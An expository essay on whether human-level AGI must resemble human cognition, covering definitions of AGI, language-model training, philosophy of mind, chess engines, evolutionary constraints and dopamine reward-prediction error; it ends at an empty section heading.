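# Whether human-level artificial general intelligence must resemble human cognition in its reward function, learning and optimisation

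## What "human-level" and "human-like" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an engineered system that can do what a competent person can do across most cognitive tasks, rather than just one. Researchers have aimed for something like this since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the modern field of artificial intelligence began. For nearly all of that time, the only general intelligence available to study was human, so it is natural to ask how much, if any, of the human pattern a machine of equal ability would have to share. People have built-in rewards and drives, such as hunger and the pleasure of company. They learn from fairly little experience and keep learning for life. Over a very long time, natural selection produced the brain that does all this.

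A system is *human-level* if it can do what a competent person can do across most cognitive tasks, whatever process it uses. It is *human-like* to the extent that it resembles people in how it works, how it learns or how it came about. An examiner can establish human-level ability by setting tasks and marking the results, but finding out whether a system is human-like requires looking inside it or knowing its history.

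A pocket calculator performs above human level at arithmetic without being human-like. It multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, using fixed circuits that operate on binary digits. It never learned arithmetic, receives no reward for right answers, and does not improve with practice. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow. Because of that narrowness, the example shows only that a machine can match people in one domain by a quite different process. Whether the same holds across most cognitive tasks at once is disputed.

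A system can be human-like without performing well. Some children who have trouble with borrowing in subtraction take the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 90 − 47, they take 0 from 7 and 4 from 9, and write 57 instead of 43. *Profiles of mathematical deficits in children with dyslexia* (2024) reports this error in 8 of 15 children who had a deficit in arithmetical procedures. The cognitive scientists Brown and Van Lehn, whose group ran the diagnostic programs BUGGY and DEBUGGY on thousands of students' work, compiled an extensive catalogue of such systematic errors, and in 1980 they proposed a theory to predict which ones would occur. A program that follows one child's faulty procedure step by step will also write 57. It models the child well but subtracts badly, and any change that made its answers more accurate would make it a worse model.

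In that case, the program resembles a human only in the steps of its procedure. Programmers could write such a program by hand, with nothing in it that corresponds to a neuron, a lesson or a teacher's approval. Anyone who asks whether a system is human-like therefore has to specify in what respect. People now argue about this mostly in relation to language models, which make the different respects easier to tell apart, but only for someone who knows roughly how developers build them.

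### How developers make a language model

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its core is a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers collect an enormous body of mostly human text, run it through the network, and at each position check what probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The score is a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces:

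L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, N for the number of tokens and xₜ for the token at position t. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, given the earlier ones. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. A network that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would add about 10.8 at every position. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because human writing is not fully predictable.

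To reduce the loss, a procedure called gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next word well takes much more than grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that it requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that this is why a network trained on such a specialised task can do so many other things.

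A network fresh from pretraining continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, since plenty of human text consists of one question followed by another. Developers therefore usually show it examples of good answers and then train it on human preferences. People look at two answers, A and B, to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that, in the usual version,

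P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 2-point lead means a chance of about 88%. The language model then learns by trial, which is called reinforcement learning. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In some versions, another AI system does part of the judging.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, generally writing out long working before each answer. An automatic check determines whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody has to judge whether the working resembles a person's. The check may compare a number with the known solution, run software tests, or use a proof checker. If 3 of 16 attempts succeed, the update raises the probability of the token sequences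 in those 3 and lowers it for the other 13.

After that, the weights stay fixed in most products. Whatever a model learns during a conversation is held in the context window, the text available to the model, and is lost with that text unless another part of the system saves it.

### Where resemblance can lie

There are four places in which a system like this might resemble a person or fail to.

One is the training signal, which is any quantity that gives a learner feedback on how well it is doing. It may be a loss function, as in pretraining, or a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens to an agent. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase that number. A person's signals include pain, the taste of food and other people's approval. A language model's signals are the next-token loss, the reward model's score and the automatic check. Human raters' approval also enters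 into the model's signals, so they partly overlap with a person's.

A learning algorithm is the rule by which experience changes a system's knowledge or behaviour, and an optimiser is a process that searches for settings that score better on some measure. Gradient descent fills both roles when developers train a language model, so the two are easy to confuse, but they are separate in humans. The optimiser was natural selection, which searched among genomes over many generations. Among its results is the human learning algorithm, the rules by which a child's brain changes when the child learns to subtract.

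The fourth place is the system's internal representations, the patterns inside it that stand for things such as a number, a street plan or another person's mood. In a language model, these arise from the training signal, the learning algorithm, the optimiser and the data, without anyone specifying them. Because people wrote most of the data, the representations could resemble human ones even if the rest of the process did not, but they could also differ when the rest was similar. Resemblance in one of the four places is therefore at most a reason to look for it in the others.

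### What "must" can mean

The claim that AGI must resemble human cognition could mean any of four things, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

| Strength of "must" | The claim about some human feature | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically necessary | A human-level system without the feature is a contradiction | One coherent description of such a system |
| Necessary in engineering practice | Nobody can build such a system with the data, time, money and computing power people will really have | A working system, or good evidence that one is within reach |
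| The likely outcome | The first human-level systems will probably have the feature, needed or not | Signs that developers are getting there by another road |
| Needed for safety | A human-level system without the feature would be too dangerous to rely on | A dependable way to make such a system safe |

Sympathy illustrates the difference between the logical claim and the safety claim. It is easy to describe a machine that proves theorems, runs a company and feels nothing for anybody, so the logical claim that human-level intelligence requires sympathy looks weak. The safety claim about sympathy is still a serious one. Showing that unsympathetic machines are possible would not weaken it and, if anything, would make it more pressing.

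An old thought experiment refutes the logical claim for tasks done through a keyboard, but not the practical one. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises it in a comment under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. It involves a table that lists every way a typed conversation could have gone so far, with a suitable reply beside each. A machine that only looked up entries could handle any keyboard task, and it would share nothing with human thought. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different sequences of just 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. No one will ever build the table, so it has no bearing on what engineers need.

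### How definitions of AGI handle the difference

Definitions of AGI have mixed performance with process from the beginning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who asked for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could do work that would otherwise need a human mind. Complexity describes how a system is built, and the other criteria describe what it can do. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title.

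In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of research papers, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) explain why they thought the new term more sensible than "Human-Level Intelligence", which some workshops were then using. The systems in the book did not necessarily aim to emulate the brain. Human ability also varies so much across tasks that the editors found it very difficult to say what a human level would be for a machine "fundamentally non-human-like in conception". Their own loose definition asks for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. This definition does not require AGI to resemble humans, but it also sets no threshold for deciding whether a system qualifies.

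*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), defines AGI by comparison with human performance but does not require it to work as humans do. The first of the six principles it draws from nine earlier definitions is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". On this view, an AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way, or be conscious. The paper rates systems on generality and on performance, which it measures in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Calculator software is at Level 0, "No AI", despite its accuracy.

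A definition of this sort settles by stipulation whether human-level AGI must logically resemble human cognition, but leaves open whether it must in practice. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of the requirements for AGI, but allow that a system might need experience of the physical world to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks. They also take the success of transformers, the network design behind current language models, to suggest that strict brain-based processes are not inherently necessary for AGI. That was a bold inference at the time, because the same paper rated the transformer-based chatbots of September 2023 as only "Emerging", one step below "Competent". According to Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the paper's 2025 update kept that rating.

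The DeepMind scale's percentiles make its standard look more fixed than it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, gives the scale only partial marks on this point because the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification. The result also depends on which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that drafts contracts better than the median adult may still do so far worse than the median lawyer.

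Burnell and colleagues say they measure what a system accomplishes, not how, a distinction they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. Yet their definition still draws on human psychology, because its ten faculties, including attention, memory, metacognition and social cognition, come from research on people. They concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines and that machines may have processes people lack. The human separation between language and reasoning, for example, may not apply to machines. Musser notes that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between a language model's linguistic and reasoning abilities.

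The definition modelled most closely on humans comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and breaks this down using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities based on over a century of statistical research into which test scores correlate. Ten domains each count for 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

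That zero raises a hard question about what a test of performance should count. Engineers often work around the lack of long-term memory by putting whole codebases or case histories into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness and creates a brittle illusion of generality. To avoid being misled by such substitutes, they look for the underlying abilities that people have. They object partly on grounds of performance, saying that the workaround is costly and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a three-week task would expose the fault without any theory of human memory. But suppose a later system completed that task using long contexts and good notes. It would meet the performance standard, yet it could still lose marks on a test modelled on human memory. The score would then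 partly measure whether the system is human-like, as well as whether it is human-level.

By contrast, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already qualify. According to Erika Johnson's account of the piece for the University of California, the four academics think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, superhuman ability or a human design. They sort the evidence into three ascending tiers: basic conversation of the kind Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that models have met the first two and that few humans meet the third. One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, says the models learned "through processes unlike human learning".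 The four answer the objection that children need far fewer examples, in a passage quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous, by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took one year.

The reply about the chess master is sound as an argument about performance, but other parts of the case are weaker. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that the comment starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later dismisses the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. If human tasks set the standard, holding a machine to them is hardly bias. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same.

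Maudlin's deeper objection is that we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to think they produce their answers in much the way we do, so knowing how a machine works is legitimate evidence, not prejudice. One can accept this and still call a system human-level, since the term doesn't settle what counts as intelligence. But his point matters for testing. When a person passes a bar exam, the examiners can assume a great deal that they never tested, because they know what people are like. A machine that works differently may get the same mark but have quite different gaps, so it takes more tests, of more kinds, to establish that it is human-level.

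In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. Some of those who disagreed were concerned with how a system learns rather than how well it performs. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire Internet, and should learn much better than people do from far less reading. A machine could do everything a competent person can do and still not meet that requirement.

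## The general case that equal ability does not need equal design

Joscha Bach's complaint about machines that devour the Internet makes the manner of learning part of what intelligence is. People who think the manner is irrelevant usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Whether a system is human-level depends only on its performance.
2. Different processes can produce the same performance.
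3. Natural selection shaped the human brain under limits that engineers do not share, such as the size of the skull, the supply of food, the slowness of neurons and the need for every ancestor to survive.

So nothing in the idea of human-level ability requires a human design.

The points about performance and process are enough for that conclusion on their own, but the point about natural selection addresses a remaining doubt. The human brain is the only general intelligence anyone has seen, so the way it works looks like some evidence of how general intelligence has to work. That evidence is weaker if natural selection explains the brain's peculiarities.

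### Judging by performance

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He saw that the game was unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would soon give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing thought this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine can play the game well anyway. On this view, playing well is evidence that a machine thinks, but a machine that plays badly may just be poor at imitating people.

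The philosopher Ned Block argued that even passing the Turing test does not show that a machine is intelligent. His 1981 example was the lookup table that Maudlin raised, with conversations limited to an hour. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Block's verdict that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

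Like Maudlin's objection, this bears on the word "intelligent" but not on "human-level". Block also accepts that a system can be intelligent without working as humans do. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films, and only later learn that their psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide then that they were never intelligent. His position rules out some ways of producing sensible behaviour but does not require the human way, so it gives little support to the claim that AGI must be human-like.

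McDermott thinks it is too quick to conclude that the lookup table lacks intelligence. Suppose that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up code by having another program compute results in advance. If the conversation had a fixed maximum length, they could in principle continue this until only a table of replies remained, and nobody would have composed those replies. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original model. This seems to beg the question against Block, since the conversion removes exactly the processing that Block considers essential. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but holds that its verbal behaviour is enough to show this, without any appeal to its internal processing.

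The size of the table matters more for engineering. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program should have to pass the test at a reasonable size, which would force it to compress what it knows about the world. Any real machine has to do this too, because it has room for only a minute fraction of the possible conversations and must exploit regularities in them. Good performance is therefore some evidence of how a machine works, but it is weak evidence, since the brain's way of compressing knowledge of the world may be only one of many.

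### The same result by different means

Turing argued that it has no theoretical importance that brains and modern computers both use electricity. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the nineteenth century, would have run entirely on wheels and cards, and Turing held that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent.

Philosophers call the general version of this idea multiple realisability, the possibility that one mental state could exist in quite different materials. The classic source is Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published as *Psychological predicates* (1967). Putnam argued against the theory that pain is identical to a physical and chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find one such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could never occur in a creature unable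 to feel pain. The theory also has to hold for every other psychological state, so it fails if, for example, hunger has a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists.

He proposed that pain is instead a functional state. A table could list, for each state a creature can be in and each input from its senses, the probability of each action and each next state. On this view, being in pain means being in a state with the right place in such a table, whatever the creature is made of.

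Two systems that share the relevant parts of Putnam's table have the same organisation, even if they are made of different materials. An artificial brain that copied human organisation in silicon would be thoroughly human-like in how it learned and what it wanted. Putnam even regarded similar behaviour as a reason to suspect similar organisation, though a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. His argument therefore supports less than people sometimes think, and an example like Block's Martians is needed to show that organisation can differ too.

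Another argument rests on the number of possible minds. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the space of possible minds" in a 1984 paper. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) uses that paper as the starting point for a survey of ways to classify minds. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes this space as including the animals on Earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

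In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes humanity as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and says that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. Even among only the minds that a trillion bits could specify, he argues, a claim about all of them has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true.

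The calculation is a good warning against imagining oneself in a machine's place and assuming that it would do the same. It is a weaker argument against necessity, because a universal claim can be true however many cases it covers. For example, every program that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case for a list of n items, which means 22 for a list of ten. There are infinitely many such programs, but none beats the bound because it follows from the task. General intelligence might impose a similar requirement, and the size of the space does not rule that out. A commenter called stcredzero, in MinibearRex's 2012 discussion thread on the essay, makes the more practical objection that possible AIs may be boundless, but what matters is the much smaller set that our civilisation could discover in the near future.

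### Three ways to play chess

Chess offers a real case, in which three very different processes have reached the highest level of play.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by looking ahead. It went through its own possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on. At the end of each line it scored the position with a formula its engineers had built with advice from grandmasters. Then it worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its own best move.

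DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability p(a) for each legal move a, along with a forecast v of the result. A search guided by those numbers follows the promising lines and produces better move probabilities, π(a). AlphaZero plays against itself in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large weights, training then reduces

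(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

Reducing the squared difference makes the forecasts more accurate, and reducing the other part trains the network to immediately output the moves that the search took some work to find. The only feedback from outside the system is the result of the game.

A grandmaster recognises familiar patterns at a glance and calculates a few lines carefully.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | Grandmaster |
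|---|---|---|---|
| Source of chess knowledge | Engineers, grandmaster advisers, records of past games | About 44 million games against itself | Coaches, books and thousands of games |
| Feedback | Engineers' adjustments to the formula | Win, draw or loss | Results, but also praise, money, pride and shame |
| Positions examined in three minutes | Roughly 18 to 36 billion | About 11 million | Perhaps a few dozen |

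AlphaZero is more like a grandmaster than Deep Blue was in one respect, because it uses learned judgement to choose which lines to examine. But it is less like any human player in how many games it has played. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 219,000, or half of one per cent of AlphaZero's total. Its reward is also much simpler than a person's, and it plays better than any human without motives such as vanity or the wish to please a coach.

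### Whether narrow examples are enough

But all of this concerns one board game. Some years before the current language models, Bostrom and Yudkowsky noted that AI professionals almost universally agreed that AI fell short of people in some critical sense, even though it had beaten them at chess and in many other specific domains. They also mention the suspicion that people stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it, as happened with chess after Deep Blue. The suspicion has some merit, but researchers also discovered that a machine could play chess superbly without the other abilities that make up human intelligence, though the game had seemed to draw on all of them.

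One reply is to combine the narrow systems, but this covers only tasks that someone has listed in advance. If some non-human process can do each task on the list, then a collection of these processes, with a switch to choose between them, can do them all. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI also requires the ability to learn tasks that nobody foresaw. The switch, and whatever builds a new process when no existing one will do, would have to provide that generality, and we have not explained how. Someone could reasonably hold that this missing part has to resemble human learning, even if the rest is very different.

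Language models make that position harder to hold without further argument. The same network can draft a contract, write software and solve olympiad problems, and developers trained it in a way that no child learns. But language models aren't a clean counterexample, because their training data consists largely of things people wrote, and a critic can say that the human process is still at work in them indirectly. So the narrow examples remove a presumption that high ability needs human methods, but they don't prove that general ability is possible without them. Anyone who thinks it isn't should be able to name the human feature that general ability needs and explain why.

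### Limits that engineers do not share

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain ten times larger that used the same power for its size would need 200 watts, about twice what the whole human body uses at rest. A person with such a brain would need much more food, move less easily and be harder to give birth to. These problems might well have been fatal for an ancestor on the savannah, whereas the operator of a data centre can pay for a tenfold increase in power.

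Turing estimated in 1950 that the computer parts most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He regarded this as a margin of safety, since a machine could lose much of that speed to inefficient methods and still keep up with a brain.

Evolution also had no way to start again. Yudkowsky gives the example of ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years and is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Once many other genes depend on a gene, almost any mutation in it breaks something, and creatures that carry the mutation die or leave fewer offspring. An engineer can take a design apart and rebuild it differently, even if it doesn't work in the meantime. Turing thought an experimenter could also improve on natural selection by tracing a weakness to its cause and choosing a change likely to fix it, without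 waiting for random mutations. Although he saw no need for machines to think as people do, he suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it, trying one version after another.

The most detailed account of how these limits bear on AI is Kokotajlo's January 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. In discussing how soon AI would transform the world, he argues against inferring from the brain's complexity, efficiency and mystery that human-level AI must be far off. Even if such AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long as a human life, he says, the brain would still look just as it does. The extra size was not an option for natural selection, and neither was the extra training time, because a childhood ten times as long offers ten times as many chances to be eaten. But selection acted on millions of individuals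 over millions of generations, which gave intricate shortcuts and instincts ample opportunity to evolve. Kokotajlo adds that a very capable brain with no instincts would have been unfit if it did not care about reproduction, so much of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability.

The reasoning is easy to put in terms of probability. Let S be the claim that some simple but larger design would be enough, and let B be the fact that the brain is as intricate as it is. Then

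P(S | B) / P(not S | B) = [P(B | S) / P(B | not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)]

If we would expect an intricate brain whether or not S is true, the first bracket is close to 1 and the fact that the brain is intricate barely changes the odds of S. For example, if S starts at 50%, and an intricate brain is 95% likely if S is true and certain if S is false, the probability of S falls only to about 49%.

Engineers are freer than evolution was in some ways, but they have to pay for electricity and finish within a few years, and they can try far fewer designs. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, argues that there is no unique design for intelligence, because different designs suit different requirements. He also allows that building the software equivalent of an adult brain ready-made might be possible in theory but impossible in practice if the system had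 to meet human-like limits on weight, size, speed and energy. Relaxing those limits may open up designs that natural selection could never have reached, unless other obstacles block them.

### Birds and aircraft

Kokotajlo's main precedent is powered flight, which people achieved without flapping wings or a full understanding of how birds fly. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have correctly pointed out that birds flap their wings while the proposed machines had fixed wings and propellers, and that nobody knew how birds kept their balance or how a buzzard could cross the sky without a wingbeat. Aircraft nevertheless flew within a few years, though they were far less energy-efficient than birds and far worse at taking off from rough ground. There is still no full aerodynamic theory of flapping flight.

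On Kokotajlo's account, weak engines had held inventors back. With a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, he plotted the power-to-weight ratio of historical engines and found that people first flew around the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He infers that the Wright brothers' ingenuity determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. More power made a working design easier to find, though it did not make every design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times stronger. Kokotajlo suspects that the size of neural networks and the length of their training play the same role in AI as engine power did in flight.

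He calls this weak evidence and wants to know whether flight was typical. Nuclear fusion suggests that it may not have been. The Sun's design is very simple, a mass of hydrogen so large that its own gravity compresses and heats it. Engineers cannot copy that. They have long known roughly what temperature and density they need instead, but they have spent decades trying to control the hot gas. This does not show that they should imitate the Sun, but it counts against the hope that the remaining details will take only a few years once the main quantities are within reach.

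### Eyes and wings

A better objection is that hard problems may have few workable solutions. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved wings separately. Putnam conceded that octopuses and mammals evolved virtually identical eye structures from different kinds of cells, and that evolution might conceivably always arrive at one physical basis for pain, though he thought this an ambitious hypothesis. Engineers, who were free of evolution's limits, also put wings on aircraft and lenses in cameras. General intelligence is presumably a harder problem than seeing or flying, so anyone who solves it might end up with something close to a human mind, whatever approach they started with.

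The objection is right that different limits don't guarantee different designs, but how similar two designs are depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Because of how light behaves, an eye needs some way to form an image, and a lens in front of a light-sensitive surface is a good one. Mammals and octopuses both have this arrangement, but in the mammalian eye the nerve fibres run in front of the receptors and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in the octopus they run behind the receptors and leave none. Insects use compound eyes instead. Balloons and rockets leave the ground without wings. Engineers also make wide use of the wheel, while Yudkowsky counts only three known occasions on which evolution produced one that turns freely.

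The features that successful designs share are usually the ones the physics of the task requires, and much else about them differs. If the same is true of minds, we might expect any general intelligence to need some way of learning from experience and of ranking outcomes. Putnam suggested that a creature capable of pain would need something like both. It is much harder to see why cognitive tasks in general would require hunger, embarrassment or a wish for revenge. More serious candidates for shared features fall between these extremes, including the possibility that separately trained systems arrive at the same internal representations and the claim that one learning algorithm underlies all general intelligence. The examples of eyes and wings are a reason to investigate such ideas, but they can't establish whether the ideas are true.

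### What remains open

The argument shows that a human-level system without human design is not a contradiction. Block's Martians are a coherent example of such a system, and none of the objections shows otherwise. The argument does not refute the practical claim, and it does not address whether the first AGI will happen to be human-like or whether we would be safer if it were.

Kokotajlo says a good argument for a practical obstacle would identify a particular property of the brain, show that powerful AI probably needs it, and show that engineers won't obtain it soon after their systems are large enough and have trained for long enough. A claim that the property is necessary doesn't require the last step, since a necessary property can be easy to build. His example is the human ability to learn from little data. Some jobs, such as call-centre work, generate plenty of examples, but managing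 a corporation or leading an army doesn't, and a slow learner might make ruinous mistakes or find that the world had changed before it became competent. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that no machine would fly until it matched the energy efficiency of a bird.

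## How the human reward function works

If general intelligence needs some particular property of the brain, the human reward function is a serious candidate. AlphaZero's reward depends only on the result of a game, whereas the human reward function must make people want water, company, the answer to a puzzle and the respect of strangers. Neuroscientists understand well how animals learn from rewards, but their understanding of how the brain determines what is rewarding is much less complete.

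### Reward and prediction error

In neuroscience, reward is the positive value that a creature gives to an object, an action or an internal physical state (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*). Experimenters recognise a reward by its effect on behaviour, because animals approach it and do more of whatever led to it.

Reward is different from the burst of dopamine that often accompanies it. On the standard theory, the burst signals a prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. An effect called blocking suggests that animals learn from this gap. If a rat has learned that a light comes before food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound even though food follows every time. The rat already expects the food when it sees the light, so there is no error to learn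 from.

The usual formula for the error is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, and V is the total future reward the animal expects from a given state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. A positive δ means things turned out better than expected.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, and that γ is 1, so delay does not matter. Nothing warns the monkey that the light is coming, so the moments before it keep a value of 0. The moments after the juice also stay at 0, and only the value of the light changes. Each time the juice is due, learning adds a fraction of the error (one half in this table) to that value.

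| Trial | Value of the light | δ when the light appears | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a surprise, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many trials the light is the surprise, because it takes the monkey from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1. The juice then produces no error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

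### What dopamine neurons do

The firing of dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain closely resembles the last two columns of the table. In one experiment that Schultz and colleagues review, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. Several days later, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

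The same dopamine neurons responded alike to apple and juice, but not to a puff of air on the hand or salty water in the mouth. Each type of response appeared in 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food, which is evidence that dopamine contributes to learning and does not merely accompany it.

The match with the formula is impressive, but engineers and evolution did not reach the same answer independently. Data on how animals learn had inspired the method, temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. To reproduce the well-timed dip, the model also gave each cue a separate adjustable weight for every delay after the cue, but Schultz and colleagues conceded that virtually nothing was known about how the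 brain represents a cue over such periods.

A later refinement came to neuroscience from AI. In the classic theory, every dopamine neuron compares the reward with the same average expectation. AI researchers had found that their systems could learn much better, sometimes by a factor of two or more, if they predicted a range of possible rewards. To do this, different predictors give different weights to good and bad surprises. Suppose the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A predictor that weighs both kinds of surprise equally settles at 0.5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles at the prediction V where 3(1 − V) = V, which is 0.75, and one with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. A reward of 0.5 is then lower than the optimistic predictor expects and higher than the pessimistic one expects.

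Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. The amount at which a neuron's response switched from below-normal to above-normal firing differed greatly between neurons. The same 5-microlitre reward significantly raised firing in 13 of 40 cells and significantly lowered it in 10 others. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because a cell's switching point in half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half. In a second task, with cues for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward, 10 of 31 cells showed optimistic responses to the 50% cue and 9 showed pessimistic ones, while the classic theory predicts about 3 such cells by chance. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024)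 reports similar diversity in single neurons of the primate cortex.

Even this version is too simple, because some dopamine signals ramp up as a fully predictable reward approaches, when under the simple theory no prediction error should remain. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, argue that the theory can account for such patterns if learned values gradually decay. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that different groups of these neurons carry different mixtures of information about reward and behaviour. Prediction error is still a good first description of what many dopamine neurons do, but it leaves out a lot.

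### Where the reward comes from

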